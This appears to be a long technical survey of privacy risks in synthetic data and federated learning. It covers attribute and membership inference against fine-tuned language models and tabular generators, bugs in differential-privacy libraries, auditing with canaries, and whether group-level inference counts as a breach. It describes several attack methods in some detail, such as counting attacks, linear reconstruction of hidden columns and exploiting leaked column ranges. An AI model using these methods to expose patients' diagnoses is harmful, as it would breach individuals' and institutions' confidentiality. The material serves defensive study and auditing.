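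In the simpler attack, the researchers used three prompts, each an opening line from a patient, and generated 2,000 texts per prompt from each model. GPT-4o then labeled the patient's sex in each text. For the models trained on whole conversations, the average error at each of the three shares was between 0.6 and 5.6 points. For Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points.

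The attack did much worse on models trained only on the answers. When the true share of women was 30%, its estimate was off by 24 percentage points for Llama-3 and 47 for Pythia. These models still wrote patients' questions much as they had before fine-tuning, when about two thirds of the patients they invented were women.

A stronger attacker, who has similar conversations and knows the training procedure, can correct for this. Huang and colleagues trained dozens of imitation models on data with known shares of women and found words, such as "ovaries", that the models used more or less often as the share changed. They then estimated the share for the target model from how often it used those words. For Llama-3 trained on answers, this reduced the error to between 7 and 11 points.

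They also estimated how common certain conditions were in a set of 50,000 conversations. For Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, the average error was 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%), 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 for childbirth (10.6%). The average childbirth error was almost half the true share. Some of this accuracy came from the model's general knowledge, since estimates from Llama-3 without fine-tuning had errors of 3.5, 4.6 and 10.3 points.

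Neither team used DP in training. In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) generated text under DP from tweets and from the same medical conversations, then ran the counting attack on it. One method fine-tuned a language model with DP-SGD. The other started with text from a model that had not been trained on the data and repeatedly used noisy vote counts to keep the samples closest to private records. The attack's error stayed low at every ε from 1 to 4 and changed very little with ε. This is the most direct evidence that record-level DP leaves such shares exposed in practice as well as in theory.

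### What clients send without noise

Because FedKT-CSD treats class counts as public, the server learns that exactly 6,000 of the 20,000 patients have the disease. If it passes this total on, the other nine hospitals can subtract their own counts and get our hospital's exact count, 600. DP at ε = 1 would have added an error of only 1.4. A hospital also has to send zeros for any class it does not have, because otherwise the list of classes in its message shows which diseases it treats.

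Hoefler and colleagues describe an extension that adds noise to the counts, so that the guarantee also covers whether a patient is in a class. They leave its effect on accuracy for later work. If the count received an ε of 1 from the total budget, the noise would be about 4 patients, which is negligible for a class of 6,000 but a fifth of a class of 20. The extension would do almost nothing to hide our hospital's case count, because the other nine hospitals could still calculate from the noisy total that ours has about 600 cases.

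Hospitals often share other exact figures in the same way, such as their record counts, which set their weights in federated averaging. Shi and colleagues showed that even clients that send only predictions on public data reveal roughly which classes they hold.

Knowing a dataset's size can also help someone recover the share of each class when the data holder has tried to hide it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a data holder could drop records until its shares match a publicly known figure. If the national rate of the disease were 10%, our hospital could keep its 1,400 unaffected patients and 156 of the 600 affected ones. The shares would then reveal nothing unusual, but someone who knew that the hospital had 2,000 patients, and how it chose the records to drop, could work out that 444 affected patients were missing and that there were originally 600. The hospital would also have given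 up about three quarters of the cases that its diagnostic model needs.

### Protecting one chosen secret

Some defences are designed to hide a particular fact about the dataset, and one family of these follows the form of DP. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) describes attribute privacy, which protects a property of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of patients with a disease. Datasets with different proportions must produce nearly indistinguishable outputs. This requires a lot of noise, because two datasets with slightly different proportions may also differ in every other respect, and the noise has to cover all of those differences. When Wang and colleagues applied the definition to a census table of 48,842 people, the mechanism they tested distorted the data as badly as possible until the privacy parameter exceeded 44,320.

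Naidu's own defence applies to a trained model instead of a dataset. The owner fine-tunes the model on data from a contrasting population and penalises differences in error rates between demographic groups. On US income data, this reduced the difference in accuracy that revealed the training population from about 15% to under 4%. The proof covers only attackers who look at how often the model gives a positive answer, so it does not rule out more sophisticated attacks.

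Wang and colleagues proposed statistic maximal leakage as a less demanding measure. It compares an attacker's chance of guessing the secret G before and after the release:

$$\Pi=\sup\,\log\frac{\Pr[\hat G=G]}{\max_g\Pr[G=g]}$$

Here Ĝ is the attacker's guess after the release. The denominator is the chance of success for someone who hasn't seen the release and guesses the most likely value. The supremum is over every attack and every prior belief about the data. A leakage of Π therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most $e^{\Pi}$. As with DP, further processing of the release cannot increase the leakage, and the leakages of separate releases add up.

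Their preferred mechanism rounds the secret. Our hospital's number of cases could be anything from 0 to 2,000, and suppose the hospital divides this range into ten bins of about 200 values. Its 600 cases fall in the bin from 402 to 602, so it releases a table with the middle value, 502 cases, as would any other hospital in that bin. The mechanism draws the rest of the table at random from all tables with 502 cases, so that other columns, such as age, cannot reveal the real number. With ten bins, the leakage is log 10, which means the attacker's chance of guessing the exact count grows at most tenfold.

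For an attacker who starts with 2,001 equally likely possibilities, that leaves at most a one in 200 chance of guessing correctly. An insurer who knows that the share is either 10% or 30% starts with a one in two chance, so the bound is useless. The insurer's attack would work, because 200 and 600 cases fall in different bins. Only putting all counts in a single bin would stop this insurer, but then every hospital would report 1,000 cases whatever its real number.

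In a test on the census table, the secret was the difference between the proportions of white and non-white people who earned more than $50,000. A model that predicted high income had an AUC of 0.89 when trained on the original data and about 0.75 when trained on data with zero leakage. At a leakage of 2, which allows the attacker's chance of success to grow about sevenfold, the AUC was close to 0.89 again. Wang and colleagues think the model remained useful at zero leakage because the secret had little to do with the prediction task. Our hospital's case is harder because it wants to hide the share of patients with the disease the model has to diagnose.

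The mechanism also needs a list of every possible combination of attributes, such as white, male, 32 years old and holding a master's degree. In the test, leaving 100 possible combinations off the list could raise the leakage to its maximum, so the guarantee no longer protected the secret. The release can also include any combination that occurs in the private data. The 48,842 people had 22,381 different combinations, so many probably belonged to only one person. The guarantee covers only the chosen secret, so protecting those people would also require record-level DP.

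*QuanText* extends the idea to text. Deleting every record that mentions diabetes would not hide how many patients have it, because the ages and symptoms in the remaining records still reflect the original mix of patients. So the method changes related attributes too.

1. It uses a similar public dataset to learn how the attributes that recipients care about, such as topic and sentiment, depend on one another.
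2. For each part of this structure, it constructs γ candidate distributions.
3. It measures the corresponding distributions in the private texts.
4. For each part, it picks one of the k candidates closest to the real distribution at random. It then draws a target set of attributes for every text.
5. A language model rewrites each text to fit its target, using relevant snippets from the original.

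With a single attribute, such as diagnosis, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret grows by a factor of at most γ/k. This assumes that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that writing style is unrelated to content. Any dependence between style and content weakens the bound, and Wang and colleagues do not know how to measure that dependence. The bound also weakens quickly as attributes are added. For the tweets, which had three, the factor is γ/k to the eleventh power, which is 2,048 even at the strictest setting tested, γ/k = 2. Under this bound, an attacker who started with a 1 in 10,000 chance could reach about 20%, and there is no limit on what an attacker who started with better than a 1 in 2,048 chance could learn.

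The case for the method therefore rests mostly on experiments. When Wang and colleagues lowered γ/k from 12 to 2, the counting attack's average error rose from about 1 percentage point to about 10, so a 30% share might look like 20% or 40%. A combined text-quality score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. With γ/k at 8 or below, the method beat both DP text-generation methods on quality and on hiding the share. The attacker in these tests only counted, without using any knowledge of how the method chooses its candidates. The method also gives no record-level guarantee, and it copies snippets from the original texts, which is a risk for individual patients.

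These methods require the hospital to choose its secret before the release. If it hides the share of patients with the stigmatised disease but the insurer wants the share who were in intensive care, the guarantee does not apply. An older measure, maximal leakage, covers any secret, but in the census test a mechanism designed for it distorted the data more at the same level of protection. Huang and colleagues consider it impossible to hide every property and still produce a useful model, but they argue that usually only a few are confidential and that these have little to do with the model's purpose. A hospital that updates its data every month must also account for the combined leakage from all its releases. If each release could double the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, twelve releases could raise it by up to a factor of 4,096.

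## Whether the guarantee holds in practice

A DP guarantee covers a patient only if the procedure in the proof runs on that patient's real record and the software follows it exactly. Either condition can fail without leaving any sign in the synthetic data, and the published ε then overstates the protection.

### Noise added to the wrong dataset

*Using Synthetic Data to Mitigate Unfairness and Preserve Privacy* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2024) proposes a one-shot method that also tries to make the shared model fair to groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as race. Each client first turns its real records into artificial ones that should produce a fair model, then trains DP-CTGAN on them with ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. DP-CTGAN is a GAN for tables whose discriminator learns from noisy gradients. The client sends the server only DP-CTGAN's output. Wu and colleagues write that this "prevents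 any client information leakage".

In the first stage, the client looks for artificial features $\hat x$ that solve

$$\min_{\hat x}\;P=\ell\big(D,\theta(\hat D)\big)+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar s)\,a_i^{\top}\theta(\hat D)\Big)^2$$

leaving out a small term that keeps the features from growing too large. Here θ(D̂) is a simple linear model trained on the artificial records D̂, and ℓ is its error on the N real records D. The sum measures how strongly the model's score for each real person, computed from the features $a_i$, varies with that person's sensitive attribute $s_i$. The weight ρ sets how heavily the client penalises this.

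The client improves the artificial records step by step, following the gradient. For artificial record j, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \hat x_j}=\frac{\partial P}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\hat x_j}$$

The factor ∂P/∂θ is an average over all the real records and is the same for every j. If our hospital replaced one of its 2,000 patients, this factor would change, and so would all 2,000 artificial records, at each of up to 1,000 steps.

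DP-CTGAN's guarantee limits the effect of changing one record *in its input*. The post-processing property covers only steps after the noise is added. If one patient changes k of the first-stage records, the only general bound is the one for groups of k records. At ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, the group's δ exceeds 1 once k reaches 5, so the bound no longer limits that patient's effect on the output.

Suppose a deliberately bad first stage produced 2,000 records marked "disease" if Alice has the disease and 2,000 marked "healthy" if she does not. A perfectly implemented DP count of the "disease" records at ε = 1 would come out near 2,000 or near 0, so anyone who saw it could tell whether Alice has the disease.

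In the Lehigh first stage, by contrast, one patient in 2,000 probably changes each artificial record only slightly, and the real leakage may be small. But DP-CTGAN's proof depends on how many records change, however slightly. Small changes may also grow, because Wu and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Closing the gap would require a proven limit on how much one patient can change the whole first-stage dataset.

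Wu and colleagues argue that DP-CTGAN's output would satisfy DP even if the first stage returned the real records unchanged. That is true, but it covers only one case, which occurs in their experiments when ρ is zero and the fairness correction is off. They seem to assume that artificial input can only be safer than real input, but the proof requires each patient's influence to be confined to one place in the input.

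The experiments used 20,798 records of law students, split between two clients, to predict who would pass the bar exam. They measured accuracy and fairness but did not test any attack.

Even a valid record-level guarantee would not support the claim about *any* client information. In the experiments, the first stage copies every real label and sensitive attribute, so DP-CTGAN learns from data with the client's true proportions, and record-level noise barely hides those proportions. Wu and colleagues also criticise other fair methods for revealing each client's dataset size to the server. Their own clients sent as many synthetic records as they had real ones, or a tenth as many, so a server that knew the ratio could work out the size by counting rows. A client could avoid this by sending a fixed number of records.

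The proof would hold if the client reversed the order, running DP-CTGAN on the real records and then correcting for fairness using only the synthetic ones. The correction would then be post-processing, so the guarantee would stay at ε = 3. However, the client would have to use noisy data to judge what is fair to the real patients.

### Errors in the software

Even when a privacy proof is correct, the code may not match it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 privacy violations found in an audit of 12 open-source DP libraries.

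One auditing tool runs a program once on each of two neighbouring datasets. During the first run, it records the output of every function that adds noise. During the second, it uses the same random numbers and makes those functions return the recorded outputs. Everything outside the noise functions should behave identically, so any difference means private data has reached a part of the program that adds no noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function in the two runs. If they differ by more than the sensitivity the code declares, the program adds too little noise.

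| Library | What the code did | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| dpmm (AIM and PrivBayes) | Took the largest value in each column from the real data | Whether the person with an extreme value is in the data |
| Synthcity (PrivBayes) | Set the noise to zero when one setting equalled the number of columns | Exact statistics |
| MOSTLY AI engine | Ran two noisy steps on some numeric columns and counted the cost of one | Up to twice the stated ε |
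| Diffprivlib (logistic regression) | Listed the classes that occur in the real labels | Whether anyone has a rare diagnosis |
| SmartNoise SDK (covariance) | Clipped the data, then computed the result from the unclipped version | An outlier's record |
| Opacus (DP-SGD) | Scaled the gradients by the exact number of records | The size of a small dataset |

The dpmm error is easy to overlook because a column's range doesn't look like a result computed from the data. Suppose our hospital's oldest patient is 97 and the next oldest is 91. The generator allows ages up to 97 if her record is included, but only up to 91 if it isn't. If the synthetic data contain a 94-year-old, an attacker who knows the other patients can be certain she was in the real data. That output has probability zero without her record, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss. The remedy is to set the range in advance, for example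 0 to 120, or to use part of the privacy budget to estimate it.

The SmartNoise error would be just as damaging in FedKT-CSD, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.84 times the clipping length R. Suppose the code mistakenly summed the unclipped vectors and one scan's vector was ten times as long as R. Swapping that scan for another could then move the sum by 11R instead of 2R, raising μ for this release from 1.09 to about 6. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the largest share of such patients an attacker could identify would rise from 11% to more than 99.9%.

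Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on the specific implementation. Cebere and colleagues found a violation in dpmm's implementation of the AIM algorithm, but none in those from Synthcity, Private-PGM and OpenDP. Private-PGM's implementation of another algorithm, JAM, used a sensitivity of 2 when the true value was 4. JAM's original code had the correct value, so the error seems to have been introduced when the algorithm was moved to Private-PGM. An accounting error in SmartNoise SQL instead overstated the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily but does not weaken privacy.

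The count of 13 is a minimum, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation. A clean result is also weak evidence that an implementation is correct, because the tool tests particular pairs of datasets and can miss bugs that appear only with an unusual dataset or a rare random event. Cebere and colleagues recommend building on libraries such as OpenDP, which assemble programs from vetted components and track sensitivity automatically.

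### What an attack can prove

Anyone who cannot inspect the code can still attack the output. The bound on membership inference, TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, can be turned round:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If an attack identifies 20% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, so a company that advertised ε = 1 for that release would be wrong. If the attack identifies only 1.5% of members while still flagging 1% of outsiders, ε must be at least 0.4. That is consistent with the advertised figure, but also with an ε of 100 and a weak attack.

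The number of trials also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. Suppose an auditor tests 100 members and 100 outsiders and the attack classifies all of them correctly. With 95% confidence for each rate, the TPR is above about 97% and the FPR is below about 3%, so the audit can prove only that ε is at least about 3.5. It could not prove a larger ε even if the software had added no noise.

### Unusual records

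Audits often measure the average risk to randomly chosen records, which can hide a greater risk to unusual ones. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose which records to target. The auditor first sets aside a pool of records, such as those least like the rest or those with rare labels. Each trial generates synthetic text from a private dataset that contains either one record from the pool or none, and the attacker has to tell which.

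The experiments used hospital discharge summaries, social-media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation. Three generators each ran without noise and at ε = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The attacker measured the target's similarity to the synthetic text in 32 ways, such as shared phrases and closeness in meaning.

The best attack on the outliers reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four datasets when a language model fine-tuned without DP wrote the text. It identified 34 to 61% of members with a false-positive rate below 5%. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text did almost as well as one who could also query the generator. The discharge summaries leaked less, with an AUC of 0.64, though it was 0.77 for patients with at least eight of the recorded conditions.

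With DP, the best AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.65. Sun and colleagues conclude that membership remains detectable at every budget they tested, but they chose the best of the 32 measures after seeing the results, which weakens their evidence. Each setting had 100 trials, about half with the target present, so an uninformative measure would score anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 by chance, and the highest of many such scores could easily approach 0.6. When they combined the 32 measures into one attack without looking at the test results, its AUC under DP was typically 0.44 to 0.57, close to guessing. Without DP, the same attack reached 0.70 to 0.79 on the three exposed datasets.

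In theory, no attack against Gaussian noise can have an AUC above Φ(μ/√2). At ε = 0.5 and the small δ used here, μ is between about 0.1 and 0.14. The trials replace one record with another, which doubles μ, so the AUC should stay below 0.6 if the noise in DP-SGD behaves roughly like a single Gaussian release. Sun and colleagues report AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65 on three datasets for the fine-tuned model at ε = 0.5. Either the software gave less protection than claimed or picking the best measure inflated the scores. The second explanation is more likely because the combined attack performed close to chance.

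They found that, under DP, a tenth of the records carried about 40% of the remaining risk, compared with the 10% they would carry if the risk were spread evenly. Each record's risk is its average score when it was in the data minus its average score when it was not, and the total counts only the positive differences.

However, random noise would produce almost the same figure. Only 19 to 36 records per pool had enough trials, so a tenth means two to four records. If 30 records had differences drawn at random from a normal distribution around zero, the top three would hold about 42% of the positive total. The top records also changed from one release to the next, and none of the five characteristics that Sun and colleagues tested, such as length or unusual wording, usefully predicted which records they would be. They call the evidence for concentration under DP suggestive rather than conclusive,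 and even "suggestive" may overstate it.

There is better evidence that outliers are more exposed than ordinary records. In two settings, Sun and colleagues pooled both kinds of record and compared them against the same non-members. For EU legislation without DP, the attack identified 50% of the outliers and 12% of the random records at a 5% false-positive rate. For the drug posts at ε = 4, it identified 7% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance, though the outliers' AUC was higher by 0.13. DP limits the risk to every record, but that risk is usually far below the limit for an ordinary record and closer to it for an unusual one. The hospital's 97-year-old transplant patient should therefore expect less protection than the average patient.

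### Filling in hidden fields

An employer who already knows that someone was a patient cares less about membership than about the diagnosis. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) tests fourteen attacks on thirteen ways of producing synthetic or de-identified tables, using five datasets. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, and tries to fill in the other columns. Most of the attacks train a model on the synthetic table to predict the hidden columns from the known ones, then apply it to the real person.

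The choice of generator mattered far more than the choice of attack. On US census records with 10,000 rows, the three strongest attacks usually scored within about three points of each other on any one table. A random forest attack scored 16% against a DP generator at ε = 0.1 and 52% against a table whose publisher had only removed the most identifiable rows. The score weights rare values more heavily, and always guessing the most common value scored about 10%.

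For each of six DP generators, the average attack score on the census data rose by 6 to 11 points between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, then changed by at most about 3.5 points between ε = 10 and ε = 1,000. For MST, which builds its synthetic table from noisy counts of pairs of columns, the random forest scored 16.0% at ε = 0.1, 24.1% at ε = 10 and 25.4% at ε = 1,000. Golob and colleagues explain the smaller change above ε = 10 by saying that noise is no longer the main limit. A generator that stores only counts for pairs of columns cannot reproduce a detail that involves five columns, however accurate those counts are.

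This levelling off does not make ε = 1,000 safe, because it describes known attacks on average records, and the guarantee at that ε rules out almost no leakage. It also applies only to reconstruction attacks. Golob and colleagues cite work in which membership attacks on two of the same generators kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Their own simple membership tests, based on the distance to the nearest synthetic record, stayed near chance for the DP generators at every privacy budget, so an auditor using only those tests could not have distinguished strong noise from almost none.

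An attack can score highly because the generator memorised the person or because the synthetic data shows a pattern that holds for everyone like them. Golob and colleagues distinguish these causes by running the same attack on people whose records were in the training data and on people from the same population whose records were not. The table gives some of their results for guessing whether a person's income is high or low, where blind guessing scores 50%.

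| How the table was made | People in the data | People not in the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable rows removed | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model, no DP) | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (statistical, no DP) | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 62.6% | 61.6% | 1.0 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 |

Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal similar amounts about people who were never in the data. TabDDPM also reveals additional information about the people it trained on, even though none of its records is real. For the differentially private generators, the difference between what they revealed about people in the training data and people outside it ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points. None of these differences was clearly above zero, even at ε = 1,000.

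That is good evidence that these generators rarely memorise. But a one-point difference among 1,000 people could also come from an attack that gives certain answers for 20 of them and random guesses for the rest. The guarantee rules out such an attack at ε = 1 but not at ε = 1,000.

### Solving for a whole column

An attacker can also compute statistics from the synthetic table. In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) assume the attacker knows every column for every patient except one yes-or-no column, such as the diagnosis.

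Suppose there are three patients: Ann, a woman in her sixties; Beth, a woman in her seventies; and Carl, a man in his sixties. The synthetic data suggest that one woman has the disease and that two people in their sixties do. If A, B and C are 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, then A + B = 1 and A + C = 2. The only solution is that Ann and Carl have the disease and Beth does not. Together, the two statistics reveal all three diagnoses, even though each covers two people.

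With thousands of patients and inexact statistics, the attacker writes many such equations and uses linear programming to find the column that fits them with the smallest total error. A check on the distance to the closest record can miss this leak.

To make sure they were measuring leakage about individuals, Annamalai and colleagues chose the target's secret value by coin toss before generating the synthetic data. Population patterns therefore could not help the attacker, and guessing would be right only half the time. The attack inferred the value with up to 94.8% accuracy, and it worked on arbitrary patients as well as outliers.

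The attack also worked much better when the data holder released more synthetic records from the same generator, because a larger sample gives more accurate statistics. With DP, extra records cannot raise the leakage above the guaranteed limit, but they can bring it closer to that limit. An audit of 2,000 synthetic records is therefore weak evidence about the leakage from a release of a million. Annamalai and colleagues found that some DP generators resisted the attack in specific settings while keeping the data useful, though only with weak formal guarantees.

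The attack may not be the strongest available. Golob and colleagues tested it on single yes-or-no columns and found it did no better than a random forest. On average, it also scored slightly worse on their measure of memorisation, the difference between its results for people in the data and people outside it. The attack matters more for showing that accurate statistics can be enough to expose individuals, the problem that led to DP.

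### Planted records

An auditor can plant artificial records, known as canaries, and try to detect those instead of real people's records. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, write canaries with a language model, using settings that make its word choices unusually random. The canaries look roughly like real emails but are odd enough to leave a trace in a model trained on them. The auditor adds one set to the private data and keeps a second set, made in the same way, as a control.

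To audit a synthetic dataset, Mitchell and colleagues train a second model on the synthetic text alone and check whether it assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to the control ones. Even if no phrase from a private email reappears in the synthetic text, the email may slightly shift many word choices, and the second model adds up those small shifts. They report that this detects considerably more than earlier methods, which look for similar texts or repeated pairs of words.

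Because no canary belongs to a real person, auditors can read them and plant several copies without exposing anyone. Planting the same record five times shows roughly what happens to a patient with five similar entries, for whom the record-level guarantee is weaker. But canaries are unusual by design, so the result describes a near-worst case rather than the risk to a typical patient. The number of canaries also limits how high the estimate of μ can go. With 3,000 in each set, a perfect attack would give an estimate of 7.17, and the true value could be much higher.

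*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses no canaries. The auditor randomly holds back some real records, generates synthetic data from the rest, and searches it for rare details from either group, such as a phone number that belongs to one person. A match with someone whose record was held back cannot have come from that record. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantoms, and they were common. In a finance dataset, 271 of 763 apparent disclosures of personal information were phantoms, perhaps because the generator had learned a common area code or because a language model had already seen the data.

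Comparing the training records with held-back records also gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose the hospital trains on half of its records, and the synthetic data contain 300 rare details from that half and 100 from the other. Counting all 400 as leaks would overstate the problem, because those 100 came from records not used in training. Someone who guessed that each detail came from the training half would be right 75% of the time. With δ = 0, ε-DP allows a success rate of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, so ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, before allowing for chance.

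In FedKT-CSD, where the server adds the noise, any of our ten hospitals could also use canaries to check that noise. The hospital would include a few artificial scans in its own contribution and see whether it can detect them in the finished images. If it detects them more reliably than ε = 10 allows, the server has added too little noise or none. If it does not detect them, the noise may be there, or the attack may be too weak. The test covers only what the server released, so it cannot show whether the server kept the exact totals.

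## Whether learning about a group is a privacy breach

Suppose the server adds the right noise and the software has no bugs, but an insurer still learns from the synthetic data that about 30% of our hospital's patients have the stigmatised disease. No attack on a single record has succeeded. Some researchers conclude that nobody has lost privacy and that the data have worked as intended. Others think somebody has lost privacy, but they disagree about whether it is the hospital, its patients as a group, or particular patients whose records depend on one another.

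### The smoking argument

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known defence of such inferences. Its ten signatories include Dwork, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, three of the four researchers who introduced differential privacy in 2006. They imagine a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that he smokes can infer that his risk is higher. Scientists established the link before he was born, so they cannot have used his records. Calling this inference a violation of his privacy would, they write, "define science to be a privacy attack".

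Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses, using the ethnic makeup of each US census block. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private (DP) census data as with the 2010 data, so they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues, responding to this dispute, drew the opposite conclusion, because DP should leave such patterns intact. They point out that a voter who moves across the country gets a different prediction. In their view, the prediction therefore describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and reveals nothing about her in particular.

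The disagreement is about what to compare. DP compares a release that includes a patient's record with one that leaves it out. The alternative is to compare what an attacker believes about the patient before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls that alternative problematic because it treats everything anyone learns from the data as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Suppose an insurer knows that Alice is a patient at our hospital but knows nothing else about her health. If she has the disease, the exact figures with her record give her a 600 in 2,000 chance of having it, or 30%. Without her record, they give 599 in 1,999, or 29.97%. The insurer may have started from a national rate of 10%, so its estimate of her risk may have risen sharply, but almost none of that change came from her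 record.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, applies similar reasoning to property inference. Examples in the attack literature include inferring whether a classifier's training images were noisy and whether a generator's were mostly of white men. Such a discovery may embarrass the model's producer, but it reveals hardly anything about a particular person. To learn one patient's diagnosis, he argues, an attacker would more naturally run a series of membership attacks, testing whether her record with one disease was in the data, then her record with another. He sees property inference mainly as a way to audit training data for bias. He also thinks defences that reduce accuracy as much as DP does may often be unnecessary.

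In *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the share of each client's data in each class far less sensitive than the raw data, and offer noise as an extra precaution. Their server needs these shares because it combines synthetic records from all the clients and gives more weight to a client's records in the classes that are common in its data. Many designs are based on the same view, without an argument for it. Hoefler and colleagues, for example, describe public class labels as the standard setting for generating data class by class.

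### Facts that hold only for one client

The smoking argument is strongest for facts that also hold for people outside the data. A model that learns which scans show a disease should work on patients at any hospital. But the 30% figure describes 2,000 particular people and may be wrong for a nearby hospital, and nobody needs it to learn what the disease looks like. The test that Golob and colleagues used for memorisation, which compares people in the data with people outside it, does not detect this difference, because an attacker who guesses diagnoses from the 30% figure would do equally well on a patient whose record the hospital left out.

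The hospital may have good reasons not to disclose the figure. Huang and colleagues give the examples of a company's typical customer profile and the fraction of a hospital's patients who have HIV, which many businesses and medical practices would not want to publish. They call leaking such information a breach of confidentiality, as distinct from a breach of an individual's privacy. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, because Bun and colleagues can be right that no patient has grounds for complaint even if the hospital has revealed something to a competitor or an insurer that it meant to keep confidential. The hospital's interest matters in collaborative learning because the hospital decides whether to take part.

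How sensitive the shared data is depends on the client. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a client held 202 scientific papers for training, with 129 in one class and none in another. Few people would mind if a server learned that about a collection of papers. If the six classes were diseases and the client were a hospital, the server would learn from the same numbers that nearly two thirds of the hospital's patients had one disease and none had another. Noise sized to hide one record would barely change those numbers. Kim and colleagues' comparison with raw data is fair, but a figure can be less sensitive than 202 medical records and still be too sensitive for the hospital to publish.

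A fact about a group also becomes harder to separate from facts about its members as the group shrinks or becomes more uniform. Suppose 40 of our hospital's patients live in the same care home and all 40 have the disease. Anyone who learns this and knows that a man from the home went to the hospital can infer his diagnosis. Removing his record leaves 39 out of 39, so the pattern doesn't depend on his participation, and record-level DP hardly hides it. Domingo-Ferrer's own definitions count this as a disclosure, because an attacker who can narrow a person down only to several records still learns that person's confidential value if it is nearly the same in all of them.

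The same problem arises with census data for small areas. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes a procedure that guesses that each person has the majority race of their block. It calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because the Census Bureau intends the majority race of any block to be inferable. That defence depends on what the publisher meant to reveal, and our hospital, which joined a project to train a diagnostic model, never meant to reveal what share of a care home was ill.

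A group can also be harmed when nobody identifies any of its members. If an insurer raises premiums across the hospital's town, healthy residents who have never been patients will pay more, and no privacy guarantee for the hospital's records covers them. A defender of the smoking argument can reply that the harm comes from how the insurer uses a true fact, and that rules against discrimination are a better remedy than noise, because noise that hid the town's high rate from insurers would also hide it from health officials. I find that reply persuasive for facts with a public use, but it does little to justify publishing a figure the model does not need.

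### Records that depend on one another

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) gives the best-known example in which the pattern concerns one person. Bob lives with nine relatives, and if any of the ten catches a certain contagious disease, they all do. An attacker asks how many people at Bob's address have it, so the true answer is either 0 or 10. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise pushes the answer across the midpoint of 5 only 0.3% of the time, so the attacker can tell with 99.7% accuracy whether Bob is ill. The guarantee limits the effect of Bob's own record, but the two possible answers differ by ten records because his relatives' records change along with his.

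Removing Bob's record would only change the count from 10 to 9. By the smoking argument, his privacy is intact, since the attacker would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Kifer and Machanavajjhala object that Bob may have infected the other nine, in which case their records also contain information about him that deleting his row does not remove. They argue that privacy should limit what an attacker can infer about a person's part in the process that generated the data, which can affect more than that person's own row.

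The example also shows that a less-informed attacker can gain more than a better-informed one. An attacker who knows only how the disease spreads learns something about Bob from the count, while one who already knew the nine relatives' diagnoses would know Bob's too and gain nothing.

The paper's title refers to a theorem that no method can both give useful output and protect every secret under every possible assumption about how the data arose. Useful output must distinguish some datasets from others, for example 600 cases from 200. If those were the only possible totals, and Alice had the disease only when the total was 600, anyone who saw an accurate count would learn her diagnosis. This scenario is far-fetched, but a guarantee that made no assumptions about how the data arose would have to cover it. DP avoids the problem by guaranteeing less. It limits only how much Alice's record affects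 the output, not everything someone might infer about her.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also co-wrote *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, which rejects the idea that learning about smoking violates privacy. The remaining dispute is about how to treat close ties between particular people. For small groups, a practical answer is to make the group the protected unit. The table gives the standard error that this adds to our hospital's published share of affected patients at ε = 1.

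| What the noise hides | Records | Standard error of the share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 1 | 0.07 |
| A household of ten | 10 | 0.7 |
| The care home | 40 | 2.8 |
| The whole hospital | 2,000 | 141 |

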